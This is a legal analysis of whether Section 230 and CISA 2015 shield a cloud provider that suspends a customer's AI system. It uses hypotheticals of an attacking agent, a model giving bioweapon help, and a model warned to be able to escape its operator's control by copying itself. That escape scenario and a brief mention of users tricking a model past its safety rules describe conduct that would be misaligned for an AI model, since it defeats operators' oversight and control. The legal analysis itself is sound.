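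In October 2020, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC*. Justice Thomas (2020) agreed with that decision but criticised how courts interpret Section 230. He noted that the Supreme Court had never interpreted the section, and that *Enigma* was one of the few cases in which judges had used policy and purpose to deny immunity instead of extending it. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading*, he complained that courts make the good-faith condition in (c)(2)(A) pointless by letting services use (c)(1) to defend removals. His statement is not binding, but if the Supreme Court adopted his view, providers that take material down would depend much more on proving good faith.

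The trial judge then dismissed Enigma's claims again, this time because he thought Malwarebytes' labels were opinions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed him. It held that "malicious" and "threat" were statements of fact that Enigma could try to prove false, but that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague. It also revived the claim for interference with business relations, but not the one for interference with contracts. Nearly eight years after Enigma sued, the parties were still arguing over whether its complaint was good enough to proceed. In June 2024 the trial judge refused to dismiss the remaining claims, as Tushnet (2024) reports in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*.

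### The three cases under each reading

In Case 1, the attacking agent, the provider has an easy argument on the broad reading and a fair one on most versions of the narrow reading. Commands that break into other companies' servers do what malware does, and Schroeder placed malware close to harassment. The customer's permission to attack doesn't matter because the provider didn't know of it. On Candeub and Volokh's stricter version, the provider would need to find computer intrusion somewhere in the 1996 Act. It could point to the heading "Obscene, Harassing, and Wrongful Utilization of Telecommunications Facilities", but the provisions under that heading mostly concern speech.

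The two readings differ most on Case 2, the weapons adviser. Almost anyone would object to detailed help towards a biological weapon, so the broad reading easily covers it. The narrow reading is harder to apply, because technical instructions are not sexual or harassing, and it is hard to call a laboratory protocol "excessively violent". The provider could argue that directions for mass killing are at least as bad as a violent film. However, Candeub and Volokh give factual assertions about epidemics as an example of speech whose removal Section 230 would *not* protect. They had social-media posts in mind, but the customer's lawyers would quote the line. The counterfeit-coin ruling would also help the customer, because it suggests that material is not "objectionable" merely because it may be illegal.

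Case 3, the precaution, is the hardest on either reading. The provider has only a warning about what the model might do, without an attack or a dangerous answer to point to. Its best comparison is with antivirus software, which blocks a program before it does damage. If Kaspersky could treat an advertising program as objectionable because of how it was built, a provider could treat a set of weights the same way. The comparison works best if the warning identifies something specific in the model, such as a tested ability to copy itself.

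The customer would cite *Song fi* to argue that material is not objectionable just because it causes the provider a problem, whether that is inflated view counts on YouTube or a model that may be hard to control. On the strict narrow reading, the provider would probably lose, since the 1996 Act contains nothing comparable to such a model. On the broad reading, it would have a reasonable chance, but the court would then look very closely at whether it really believed the warning.

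### What good faith requires

Section 230 does not define good faith. Its core is usually honesty, meaning that the provider must believe the reason it gives for suspending the customer and must not be using that reason to hide another. Candeub and Volokh cite rulings from other fields that describe good faith as acting openly, honestly and sincerely. They suggest that a service might fail this test if it quoted neutral terms while secretly applying different rules.

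A provider can therefore be wrong and still act in good faith, but it is less clear whether it can be unreasonable and still do so. AWS's suspension clause requires a reasonable judgement. Section 230 does not use the word "reasonable", but judges have introduced the concept anyway, mostly in lawsuits by bulk emailers against the companies that filter their email.

In *e360Insight v. Comcast* (2008), a federal court in Illinois held that a provider could still make its own good-faith judgement even if the sender had complied with CAN-SPAM, the federal law on bulk email. By the same logic, the customers in the three test cases could not defeat the immunity just by showing that they had broken no law.

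In *Smith v. TRUSTe* (2010), a federal court in New Jersey also considered blocked email. Candeub and Volokh cite it in support of the broad reading, under which the test is whether the provider considers the material objectionable, not whether it meets some outside standard.

The California decision in *Holomaxx v. Microsoft* (2011) is more cautious. According to the Ninth Circuit, the judge acknowledged that a provider's subjective view has limits, but found that the emails were reasonably objectionable even though the recipients had signed up for them.

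In these rulings, judges use reasonableness as a check on honesty and as an outer limit on what can count as objectionable, not as a separate condition. A provider would be unwise to rely on that distinction. A spam filter's mistake puts a message in the wrong folder, whereas the suspension in the test cases costs the customer $5.55 million. A judge deciding whether the provider honestly believed an anonymous tip will want to know why the provider did not spend an hour checking the tip.

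### The evidence in *RNC v. Google*

The most detailed recent ruling on good faith is *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The Republican National Committee (RNC) alleged that Gmail sent nearly all its fundraising emails to spam at the end of each month, when it usually raised the most money. Google offered several explanations, including user complaints and a fault in how the RNC authenticated its messages. The RNC's email contractors disputed these explanations.

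As an experiment, the RNC also sent two groups of people emails that were identical except for the link to a donation page. One version reached inboxes at the normal rate, while the other went almost entirely to spam. The difference was odd, but it weakened the RNC's theory because both versions had the same political content. The RNC conceded that the filter did not seem to be reacting to what the emails said.

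Its best evidence was a study from North Carolina State University, which found that Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Judge Calabretta accepted that this was some evidence of bad faith but held that it was not enough alone. The study had found no reason to think that the bias was deliberate. Outlook and Yahoo marked a higher share of Democratic emails as spam, though by a smaller margin. Gmail's filter also responded faster to what users did, which made user behaviour a more plausible cause than political hostility. The judge called the question "relatively close" and dismissed the case, with permission to amend some of the claims.

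The RNC came back with new allegations that the diversions had stopped as soon as it sued in October 2022, even though it was sending more email than before, and that Google's own data put the RNC's spam rate within Google's recommended limits. In July 2024 Calabretta rejected the Section 230 defence. Goldman criticises that ruling in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*. Google still won, because the RNC's claims failed under the ordinary law that applied to them.

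The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in an unpublished decision on January 16, 2026. According to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026), the judges relied on state law, reasoning that Google was not a common carrier for email, that the RNC was not a Gmail user, and that a duty of care towards senders might discourage useful filtering. The appeal therefore did not settle what a plaintiff has to allege about good faith.

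A cloud provider should not expect to escape liability as Google did. The RNC was complaining about a free service it did not use, whereas a suspended customer has a contract and pays for the processors it uses, so its claims are much more likely to survive if the immunity fails.

The two RNC rulings and *Enigma* suggest what makes an allegation of pretext (a false reason that hides the real one) convincing. In 2023, suspicious timing and doubtful explanations were not enough, because innocent causes fitted the facts at least as well. The 2024 complaint alleged that the conduct stopped when the lawsuit began and that the sender met the provider's own standards, which were harder to explain innocently. Enigma could point to eight years without a complaint, followed by new criteria that immediately caught a rival.

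### When a judge can decide good faith early

Good faith is usually hard to decide without evidence because it depends on someone's state of mind. A provider can first try to end the case with a *motion to dismiss*, which the judge decides mainly by reading the complaint and assuming that the facts it alleges are true. The customer has to allege facts that make bad faith plausible, rather than merely assert it. The RNC's first complaint failed because it offered only speculation.

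In his 2023 order, Calabretta cited earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that Section 230 should protect companies from long and costly litigation and that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity. A provider that wins early avoids *discovery*, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Goldman (2023), in *Section 230 Protects Gmail’s Spam Filter*, considers this an important benefit of the first RNC ruling.

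If the motion fails, the provider has to produce its messages and records. It can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Otherwise a jury may have to decide what the provider's staff believed when they paused the machines.

In *Ninth Circuit Doubles Down on Bad Ruling That Undermines Cybersecurity*, Goldman predicted that Malwarebytes would probably show eventually that it had no anticompetitive motive. If so, it would have paid for years of litigation to establish an immunity it deserved from the start. The criticism is fair, but a rule that let judges dismiss such cases without looking at motive would protect a dishonest competitor as quickly as an honest one.

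### A provider that sells rival models

*Enigma* matters to cloud firms because some compete with their customers. Google, for example, sells its Gemini models and also rents computing power to other AI developers.

Suppose the provider in Case 3 sells its own models and the customer is a rival developer. On Monday morning the outside laboratory warns that the rival's model can escape its operator's control. The provider pauses the rival's 1,024 processors that evening. On Wednesday its sales staff, who have noticed the outage, offer the rival's clients a discount to switch. The laboratory withdraws its warning the following week, and the provider restores service on the ninth day.

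The rival would plead that safety was a pretext, and Wednesday's emails would probably get that claim past a motion to dismiss in the Ninth Circuit. The emails do not prove that the provider suspended the rival in order to win its clients, since companies often profit from a competitor's trouble without having caused it. But at that stage the judge decides only whether the allegation is plausible and leaves the provider's innocent explanation for later.

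A provider with both motives is a harder case. Schroeder wrote of decisions "driven by anticompetitive animus" and of objections made because the material benefits a competitor. She did not say whether a provider loses its immunity when it honestly fears the model but also wants a rival offline. A sensible test would be whether the provider would have suspended a non-competing customer on the same evidence. In 2020, Tushnet raised the possibility that "animus" might require something like a violation of competition law, in which case the provider's market power would matter. That rule would help a small hosting firm more than one of the largest cloud companies.

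The provider's best evidence of equal treatment would be a record showing that it paused its own model, or an unrelated customer's, after a similar warning. The next best would be a written policy, adopted before the dispute, that states what kind of warning leads to what kind of suspension and applies to the provider's own models too. Security staff who do not answer to the people selling AI should make the decision and write down at the time what the laboratory reported, how they checked it, and why a network block would not have been enough. If the rival asks for a review, a prompt and specific reply helps, since Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes gave its affiliate no formal explanation.

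The most damaging record would show that the same laboratory had reported the same weakness in the provider's own model and that the provider had left that model running. A policy that the provider rewrote the week before the suspension would look like Malwarebytes' new criteria. A message from an executive welcoming the commercial effect would be worse if that executive had a say in the decision. If the laboratory withdrew its warning on day six and the provider had no reason to wait until day nine to restore service, the rival would argue that safety cannot explain the last three days. If the provider restored service only when the rival sued, the rival would cite the RNC's amended complaint.

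The provider should also be careful about what it tells the rival's clients. After the 2023 ruling in *Enigma*, a competitor that calls a product "malicious" or a "threat" makes a factual claim that a court can test. It is safer for the provider to tell clients that it has received a warning from a named laboratory and has paused the service while it investigates, because both statements remain true even if the laboratory is wrong.

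## Which lawsuits survive Section 230?

Even a provider that meets every condition of subsection (c)(2)(A) is immune only from liability "on account of" its restriction. A suspended customer will therefore look for a claim that falls under one of the statute's exceptions or concerns something other than the restriction. The most likely claim is breach of contract, and no appeals court has clearly decided whether (c)(2) bars such a claim.

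Most of the customer's claims would arise under state law. Section 230(e)(3) bars any state or local claim that is inconsistent with Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit has applied the section to federal claims too. The immunity is therefore broad, with fairly specific exceptions.

### The exceptions in subsection (e)

*Federal criminal law* is the first exception. It gives the provider a reason to suspend, though it doesn't help a customer that wants damages. Goldman points out in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* that Section 230 would not protect a host from federal prosecution if it knowingly kept serving users who were conspiring to commit crimes. A provider that receives convincing evidence of Case 1, the attacking agent, has the same reason to worry.

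Section 230 also provides no defence against *intellectual property* claims. An ordinary suspension should not raise such a claim, because pausing a machine copies nothing. But if the provider's staff copied the customer's model weights to test them, the customer might sue for copyright infringement or theft of trade secrets, and the provider would need a different defence.

*Communications privacy* is a more practical concern. Section 230 does not limit the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 or similar state laws, which restrict the interception and disclosure of private messages. If the provider in Case 2 (the weapons adviser) had collected other users' conversations to check its suspicion, Section 230 might protect the suspension but would not excuse an unlawful search that led to it.

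*Sex trafficking* is the newest exception. Congress added it in 2018 to allow certain civil claims and state prosecutions, but expressly left (c)(2)(A) intact. A host can therefore lose its protection for leaving trafficking material up but still be protected for taking it down.

None of these exceptions mentions contracts, property damage or competition law. A provider can argue that Congress, which excluded other fields of law from the immunity, chose not to exclude these. That argument is weaker for competition claims in the western states, where under *Enigma* a provider has no immunity if it objects to software for anticompetitive reasons.

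### Claims about something other than the restriction

Some claims need no exception to the immunity because the provider caused the harm by doing something other than suspending service. Suppose the provider lawfully pauses the 1,024 processors and then, while restoring service, carelessly overwrites the customer's saved copies. The customer could argue that it is suing over the careless restoration, which would be a good answer to an immunity defense. That argument would be less convincing if the training run failed simply because the machines stopped.

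Section 230 also doesn't protect the provider's own statements. If the provider falsely announces that the customer's model was attacking hospitals, the customer can sue for defamation. Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects the act of restricting access, and (c)(1) covers only information that someone else provided.

A customer that wants its service restored rather than money could argue that an injunction is not liability, and so falls outside subsection (c)(2), under which a provider may not be "held liable". The provider would reply that (e)(3) also bars the "cause of action", which leaves a judge no claim on which to base an order. Amazon Web Services (2024) argued that Section 230 prohibited an injunction in a dispute over the republication of an incident report. But AWS was opposing an order against publication, which it called a prior restraint, so the dispute offers little guidance on orders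 to restore service.

### Broken promises: *Barnes* and *Calise*

The Ninth Circuit has allowed some contract claims to proceed despite subsection (c)(1). The leading case arose after Cecilia Barnes left her boyfriend in late 2004 and he posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo. The profiles included nude photographs and her work contact details, and strange men began to call and visit her office. Barnes asked Yahoo several times to remove the profiles. The day before a local news programme was due to report on them, Yahoo's director of communications phoned her and promised to personally take her statements to the team that handled unauthorised profiles. Barnes sued about two months later, when Yahoo had still done nothing.

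In *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.*, Judge O'Scannlain (2009) asked what created the duty Yahoo had allegedly violated. Barnes's first claim, that Yahoo had undertaken to help her and had done so negligently, failed under Section 230(c)(1) because removing content is something publishers do. Her second claim relied on *promissory estoppel*, a rule that can make a promise binding if the other person reasonably relied on it. That claim survived (c)(1) because Yahoo's duty came from its promise, even though it had promised to remove content.

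O'Scannlain added that a service that makes an enforceable promise has agreed to give up part of its usual protection. He limited the ruling to clear promises. A general policy of monitoring content is not enough, and a service can avoid liability by stating that it does not intend to be bound.

The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to a company's standard terms in 2024. Two Facebook users who had bought goods through fraudulent advertisements sued Facebook's owner, Meta, which had promised in its terms to combat harmful conduct. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Nelson (2024) turned *Barnes* into a two-part test based on the source of the duty and what it requires the company to do. Subsection (c)(1) does not apply if the duty comes from an agreement or from a role other than publishing, but it does apply if the duty would require the company to monitor other people's content.

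On that test, the users' claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed, because Meta could have avoided liability only by vetting advertisements. Their two contract claims survived, but Nelson left the trial court to decide whether Meta's terms created an enforceable promise. According to Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, the trial court later let one of the contract claims proceed, reasoning that Meta might have literally kept its promise while acting in bad faith.

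Goldman harshly criticizes this line of cases in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, complaining that the focus on duty lets judges rearrange the precedents however they like. The test does seem to depend heavily on how a lawyer describes the duty, since Barnes won on one claim and lost on another over the same failure to remove the same profiles. The Ninth Circuit has nevertheless kept the test. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the court let users sue the maker of an anonymous messaging app over alleged misrepresentations but barred claims about the app's design. The court was still using the three-part test from *Barnes* in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026).

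By contrast, Goldman notes in *the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent* that California's state courts have repeatedly applied Section 230 to claims for breach of contract. The same customer could therefore get a different ruling in state court in San Francisco than in federal court there.

### Does (c)(2) bar a contract claim?

*Barnes* and *Calise* both interpreted (c)(1) in suits against companies that had left material up, whereas a cloud provider in the test cases would rely on (c)(2)(A) after shutting something down. In *Barnes*, Judge O'Scannlain expressly declined to decide whether (c)(2) might give Yahoo a defence to the contract claim, so that question, the most important one for a cloud firm, is open even in the Ninth Circuit.

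The wording of (c)(2) favours the provider. The promise claim in *Barnes* survived because it did not treat Yahoo as a "publisher or speaker", and those words do not appear in (c)(2). The test there is whether the provider would be liable on account of an action to restrict access. When a customer sues because the provider paused its machines, the pause is the breach, so it is hard to describe the damages as anything other than liability on account of the pause.

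The provider could also argue that the immunity would achieve little if it did not cover contract claims. Online services mostly remove their own users' material, and those users have usually agreed to terms of service. If users could avoid (c)(2) by suing for breach of those terms instead of for a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract), nearly all of them would.

The customer's best reply is O'Scannlain's point that a company can waive (c)(1) by making a promise. That point doesn't depend on the word "publisher", so a company can presumably waive (c)(2) the same way. The customer would argue that the provider took payment for reserved processors, listed the situations in which it might withdraw them, and then withdrew them in a situation that wasn't on the list.

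The strength of this waiver argument should depend on the contract. A standard promise to supply computing is a weak waiver, because almost every customer has one and the immunity would disappear if that were enough. A negotiated clause that forbids suspension without 48 hours' notice, even for suspected danger, is much stronger because the provider considered that situation and accepted the risk. Large AI developers are more likely than small ones to have such a clause, so the immunity may be least reliable against the customers with the most expensive training runs.

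Even a provider with immunity might have to refund the $552,960 for the nine days of reserved processors that the customer could not use. The customer could concede that the provider owes no damages for the suspension but argue that the refund is the price of a service it never received, not a penalty for the restriction. A court that read "on account of" broadly would reject that distinction, since the customer received nothing only because of the restriction. Still, the customer's argument is simple and the amount is easy to prove. AWS's terms address this claim by letting AWS bill for the period of suspension.

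The immunity is more useful against people who have no contract with the provider. The provider promised nothing to the hospital that relied on the customer's model, so neither *Barnes* nor the waiver argument helps the hospital. Its claim would be for a tort caused by the suspension, and (c)(2)(A) covers such claims if the provider meets the other conditions. The provider's liability caps also do not bind claimants who have no contract with it.

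### Why defendants prefer (c)(1)

A service that removes something can often rely on (c)(1) instead of (c)(2). In *Barnes*, Judge O'Scannlain wrote that (c)(1) by itself protects decisions to edit, remove or post content that comes entirely from third parties. On that view, removing a page is a publisher's decision, just like posting one.

Subsection (c)(1) appeals to defendants because it has no good-faith test and no list of objectionable material. A judge can dismiss the case without asking why the service acted, so a customer's allegations of pretext matter much less. Services still invoke (c)(1) despite Justice Thomas's complaint that this use of it makes the good-faith condition in (c)(2) pointless.

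Parler, a social network, sued AWS for suspending it in January 2021. In a footnote, Amazon Web Services' *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021) cites four rulings in favour of services that had closed accounts or deleted profiles: one for MySpace, one for Twitter and two for Facebook. The rulings support the idea that (c)(1) can cover an entire account and not just a single post. But all four cases were against social networks, and none involved cutting off a business from the computers it ran on.

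To use (c)(1), a cloud firm would first have to show that the information came from "another information content provider", meaning a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating it. Although a model is not a person or company, the customer running it is one. A chatbot's answers therefore seem to come from someone other than the cloud firm, whether a court attributes them to the customer, the developer or the user who typed the question.

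That changes if the cloud firm is also the developer. Under *Calise*, a service loses (c)(1) protection if it "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful, although supplying neutral tools is not enough. A firm that trained the weapons adviser would struggle to call the model a neutral tool. It might do better under (c)(2), because O'Scannlain said a service can still use that subsection if it helped develop the content. His reading conflicts with the one Easterbrook suggested in *GTE*, and in the western states it is the more useful authority for a provider that hosts its own models.

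The harder requirement is that the customer's claim must treat the cloud firm as a publisher. O'Scannlain described a publisher as someone who reviews material, perhaps edits it, and decides whether to publish it. Shutting down a public chatbot because of its answers is reasonably close to that, but halting a private training run is not, since nobody had submitted anything for publication. The customer would cite *Calise* to argue that the provider's duties came from its role as a seller of computing power.

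Subsection (c)(1) therefore gives the provider a plausible second defence in Case 2, a doubtful one in Case 1 and almost none in Case 3. Even in Case 2, the Ninth Circuit's contract rulings would prevent the provider from using that defence against the claim it most needs to defeat.

### *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*

The Parler lawsuit is the closest a US court has come to these questions. Parler was a lightly moderated rival to Twitter that had run on AWS since 2018. From mid-November 2020, AWS received reports of posts that threatened violence, and over about seven weeks it sent Parler more than 100 examples. Parler's chief executive admitted to a backlog of 26,000 reported posts. On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its whole account the following night. AWS promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere.

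Parler sued on January 11 and asked for an order restoring the service. It claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter in breach of federal competition law, broken its contract, and wrongfully interfered with Parler's business. The customer in the test cases would bring the same claims, plus one for damage to property.

AWS raised Section 230 against only the competition and interference claims. It argued in its brief that (c)(2) barred them because it had removed access to material it considered "excessively violent" and "harassing", and it added (c)(1) in a footnote. AWS relied on the contract itself to answer the contract claim. It did not explain this choice in the brief, but its lawyers cited *Barnes* and may have seen little reason to test that case when the suspension clause was so favourable.

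In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc*, Judge Rothstein (2021) refused the order Parler sought on January 21. Parler had argued that AWS owed it 30 days to correct any breach, and its reply argued that AWS had terminated the contract rather than suspended the service (Parler, 2021). Rothstein found that the difference did not matter, because the next clause let AWS do either immediately if Parler was in breach, and Parler had not denied that it was. Rothstein called the evidence of a conspiracy with Twitter "dwindlingly slight" and noted that AWS did not host Twitter's feed. The interference claim failed largely because, under Washington law, a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not interfere improperly.

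Rothstein did not mention Section 230, so she did not decide whether AWS provides an interactive computer service, whether suspending an entire account restricts "material" when only some of it is objectionable, or whether the immunity covers a host's business customers. She stressed that she was finding only that Parler's claims were unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, not dismissing them.

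The judge's reasoning on the contract would be hard to apply to the three test cases. Parler admitted that it hosted posts that broke AWS's rules, but the customers in the test cases have broken none, so the provider would need a suspension clause that covers a reasonable but mistaken suspicion. AWS also had weeks of correspondence to show the judge, and a provider that acts within hours of a laboratory's warning will have much less.

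Rothstein's reasoning on the injunction is more encouraging for providers. She accepted that being forced offline might cause Parler irreparable harm, but Parler conceded that damages could compensate for much of it. She also held that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent content, especially so soon after the riot. A provider in Case 3 could use the same argument against an order to switch the model back on while the warning stood. But its evidence would be weaker, because AWS could point to undisputed threats and a recent attack, while the provider would have only a prediction.

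Parler never obtained a ruling on the merits in that case. On March 2, 2021, it withdrew the federal lawsuit and filed a new one in Washington state court, alleging defamation and breach of contract, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. Law Street Media reported that Amazon had moved the new case to federal court by the next day. Rothstein eventually sent it back to state court in a sealed order, described in The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court*. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a published decision on Section 230.

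### If Congress repealed Section 230

Bills in several recent Congresses would have repealed Section 230, either immediately or on a set future date (a "sunset"). Much of the criticism concerns services that leave harmful material up. In a separate opinion in *Calise*, Judge Nelson urged his court to reconsider how far (c)(1) protects companies that know about unlawful content. A complete repeal would also end the protection for removals, but Congress could instead narrow only the protection for leaving material up, as it did in the 2018 amendment on sex trafficking.

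Repealing Section 230 would hurt a provider with a suspension clause like AWS's less than one whose contract allows immediate suspension only for an actual violation. AWS beat Parler's request without help from Section 230, and Washington's rule on interference protects a company that honestly uses its contractual rights. A provider with the narrower clause would lack that defence if its suspicion were mistaken. Repeal would also leave every provider more exposed to claims by outsiders such as the hospital.

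## Is suspending an AI system a "defensive measure"?

A provider that cannot rely on Section 230 may do better under CISA 2015, which deals with attacks on computers rather than offensive material. The act allows private companies to operate "defensive measures" against such attacks, and Congress has extended it until December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. This provision authorises defensive measures but does not grant immunity, and it covers a suspension only if the suspension meets several linked definitions.

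Since a 2022 amendment, CISA 2015 has taken most of those definitions from the Homeland Security Act, according to the U.S. Code. They appear in the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions*. The permission itself is in § 1503, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. A suspension that doesn't meet the definitions isn't illegal for that reason, because § 1503 does not "limit otherwise lawful activity", but the provider has to rely on another legal basis, such as its contract.

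### What counts as a cybersecurity threat

A *cybersecurity threat* is an action on or through an information system that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions protected by the First Amendment and actions that *solely* breach consumer terms of service or a consumer licence.

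The agent's attack in Case 1 was not a cybersecurity threat, because the companies had hired the customer to attack them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), a report on an earlier version of the bill, explains that the definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes authorised activity, such as heavy use of bandwidth that happens to cause problems. The attack looked like a threat because the agent used one company's machines to break into another's.

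The provider can still qualify because a defensive measure may address a "known or suspected" threat. The word "suspected" would be redundant if the suspicion had to be correct. The definition also doesn't require the suspicion to be reasonable, though a court would probably expect some evidence. Complaints from the staff of several companies are good evidence.

The provider must also act for a *cybersecurity purpose*, meaning the purpose of protecting a system or information from a cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability. This definition does not repeat the word "suspected", but it depends on what the provider is trying to do, so a provider trying to stop an attack can meet it even if there turns out to be no attack. A provider whose real aim was to take a rival offline would not meet it.

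The exclusion for consumer terms should not be a problem for the provider in Case 1. A company that rents 1,024 processors is hardly a consumer, and the Senate committee noted that many terms of service prohibit conduct that would be a threat anyway. Such conduct still counts as a threat because it is not "solely" a breach of terms. The committee also wrote that hackers cannot use the First Amendment as a cover for theft or destruction.

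Case 2, the weapons adviser, falls outside the definition, however dangerous its answers seem, because instructions for a biological weapon threaten people rather than computers. A court therefore need not decide whether the answers are protected speech, as the customer might argue. The Senate committee's bill did let federal agencies use the threat information they received to respond to an imminent use of a weapon of mass destruction. But that provision governed what agencies could do with the information and did not change what counts as a cybersecurity threat.

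The provider in Case 2 might argue that users attacked the model's integrity by tricking it into ignoring its safety rules, but nothing in the case suggests that they did. Even if they had, § 650 defines a *security control* as something that protects a system or its information, and a filter that refuses questions about weapons protects the public rather than the system.

In Case 3, the precaution, the dispute is over the word "action". The provider would say the action is running the model. The definition separates the action from the "unauthorized effort" it may result in, so the action can come first and be harmless in itself. If the model later copied itself onto someone else's machines, the copying would be the unauthorised effort, and the word "may" means the provider need not wait for it.

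The customer would reply that being able to do something is different from doing it. Almost any powerful software might contribute to an attack, so ordinary computing would count as a threat under the provider's reading. A court could reasonably look for evidence linking this model to a specific kind of escape. A test in which the model broke out of an environment like the customer's would come close to that, but a general prediction about models of its size would not.

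### A capability as a "security vulnerability"

The provider in Case 3 has another argument that does not depend on finding an action, because a defensive measure may also address a *security vulnerability*. Section 650 defines this as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) notes that a vulnerability, unlike a threat, does not require any adverse impact on a system. The guidance is not binding, but on this point it follows the statute's text closely.

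Read literally, the definition covers Case 3, because the ability to break out of a closed environment is an attribute of software and the barriers around that environment are security controls. The objection is that "vulnerability" normally means a weakness in the defences, not an attacker's skill. A burglar's skill at picking locks, for example, is not a defect in the lock. On the literal reading, every hacking program would be a vulnerability.

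The provider can avoid much of this objection by pointing to a weakness in the customer's defences. If the laboratory reported that the customer's environment leaves a network route open and that the model can find it, the open route is a vulnerability in the everyday sense. A warning that identifies the weak control is therefore more useful to the provider than one that only describes the model's capabilities.

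The U.S. House of Representatives' renewal bill, the *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), would help a little. As introduced, it would extend the definition of a security vulnerability to attributes that help *compromise* a control, not only those that help defeat one. It would also add a mention of AI to the technologies whose vulnerabilities companies may share information about, but it would not change the definition of a defensive measure. The Record reports that the House included the bill in its annual defence policy bill for 2027.

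According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share information about threats, thinks he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He also wants Congress to update them. But he was discussing information sharing, and a court may read the definitions more cautiously when a company relies on them to justify shutting down a customer.

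### Is a suspension the right kind of measure?

A *defensive measure* is an "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" applied to an information system, or the information on it, to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability. Pausing a customer's machines fits this general wording. The two departments' examples are much milder, such as a program that spots malicious patterns in web traffic and a firewall rule that keeps a type of malicious traffic out of a network. None involves cutting off a paying customer, but the departments say their list is incomplete.

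The main limit is that a measure does not qualify if it "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" certain systems or information. Congress was mostly concerned about *hacking back*, in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computers. A joint explanatory statement on the final Act, published by the House Intelligence Committee, gives hacking back as an example of what the Act does not permit, and also rules out running code on another entity's systems without authorisation.

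A provider faces less legal risk if it suspends an AI system by pausing its own machines from the outside, because it doesn't break into anything. If its staff instead log in to the customer's part of the machines and shut down the agent from within, the customer can claim that they entered its system and ran commands there. The staff would also see data that the provider may have promised not to look at.

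### Two readings of "not owned by"

The exclusion protects an information system and information held on or passing through "such information system not owned by" the company operating the measure. In the test cases, the provider owns the machines, and the customer normally owns the weights and data. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends on whether "not owned by" describes the system or the information.

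The phrase could describe only the information system (the *system reading*). On this reading, the exclusion protects other people's systems and whatever is on them. It does not protect a customer's data on the provider's own machines, so the provider can pause those machines and still claim to have operated a defensive measure.

The word order and the drafting history both support this reading. The phrase "not owned by" comes directly after "such information system". The bill filed in the U.S. Senate (2015) referred to "data on an information system not belonging to" the operator, which emphasizes whose system it is. The Senate committee likewise wrote about harm to another entity's systems "or data on such systems".

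On the *information reading*, the phrase describes both nouns, since a description at the end of a list often applies to everything in the list. The customer's weights would then be information the provider does not own, even though they are stored on the provider's disks. The customer could cite the two departments' 2024 guidance, which refers to harm to "another entity's information systems or data". Unlike the Senate committee, the departments did not limit this to data on the other entity's systems.

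Both readings lead to odd results. Under the information reading, a firewall that discards malicious traffic destroys information its operator does not own, and so does an antivirus program that deletes an intruder's malware. The exclusion would then rule out some of the most common security tools, including the departments' example of a firewall rule. Under the system reading, a provider could wipe the only copy of a customer's model and still call that a defensive measure.

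The system reading is probably better, because Congress is very unlikely to have meant to exclude firewalls. But a judge deciding a case about wiped model weights would be tempted to adopt the information reading, and might then have to apply it to a provider that had only paused a customer's machines.

Ownership also matters, even on the system reading. A committee amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) replaced "belonging to" with "owned by" in the House's own bill, and the final Act also uses "owned by". The change helps a large cloud firm, because a customer might say that rented machines "belong to" it but could not easily say that it owns them. But a small hosting firm that leases its servers does not own them either, so it may need its supplier's consent before taking a drastic measure.

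The customer could also argue that it owns a separate information system. Cloud customers usually rent *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers that the provider's software creates on shared hardware. The customer chooses the operating system, installs the programs and controls who can log in. If a court treated the virtual machines as a separate system owned by the customer, the provider could no longer rely on the system reading.

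### Blocking, pausing and deleting

The choice between the two readings matters more for some measures than for others.

| | Only ownership of the system counts | Ownership of the information counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Qualifies | Should qualify, if the court disregards the discarded traffic |
| Pausing with a saved copy | Qualifies | Arguable: depends on "renders unusable" |
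| Deleting | Qualifies on the wording, but a judge may resist | Excluded unless the owner consented |

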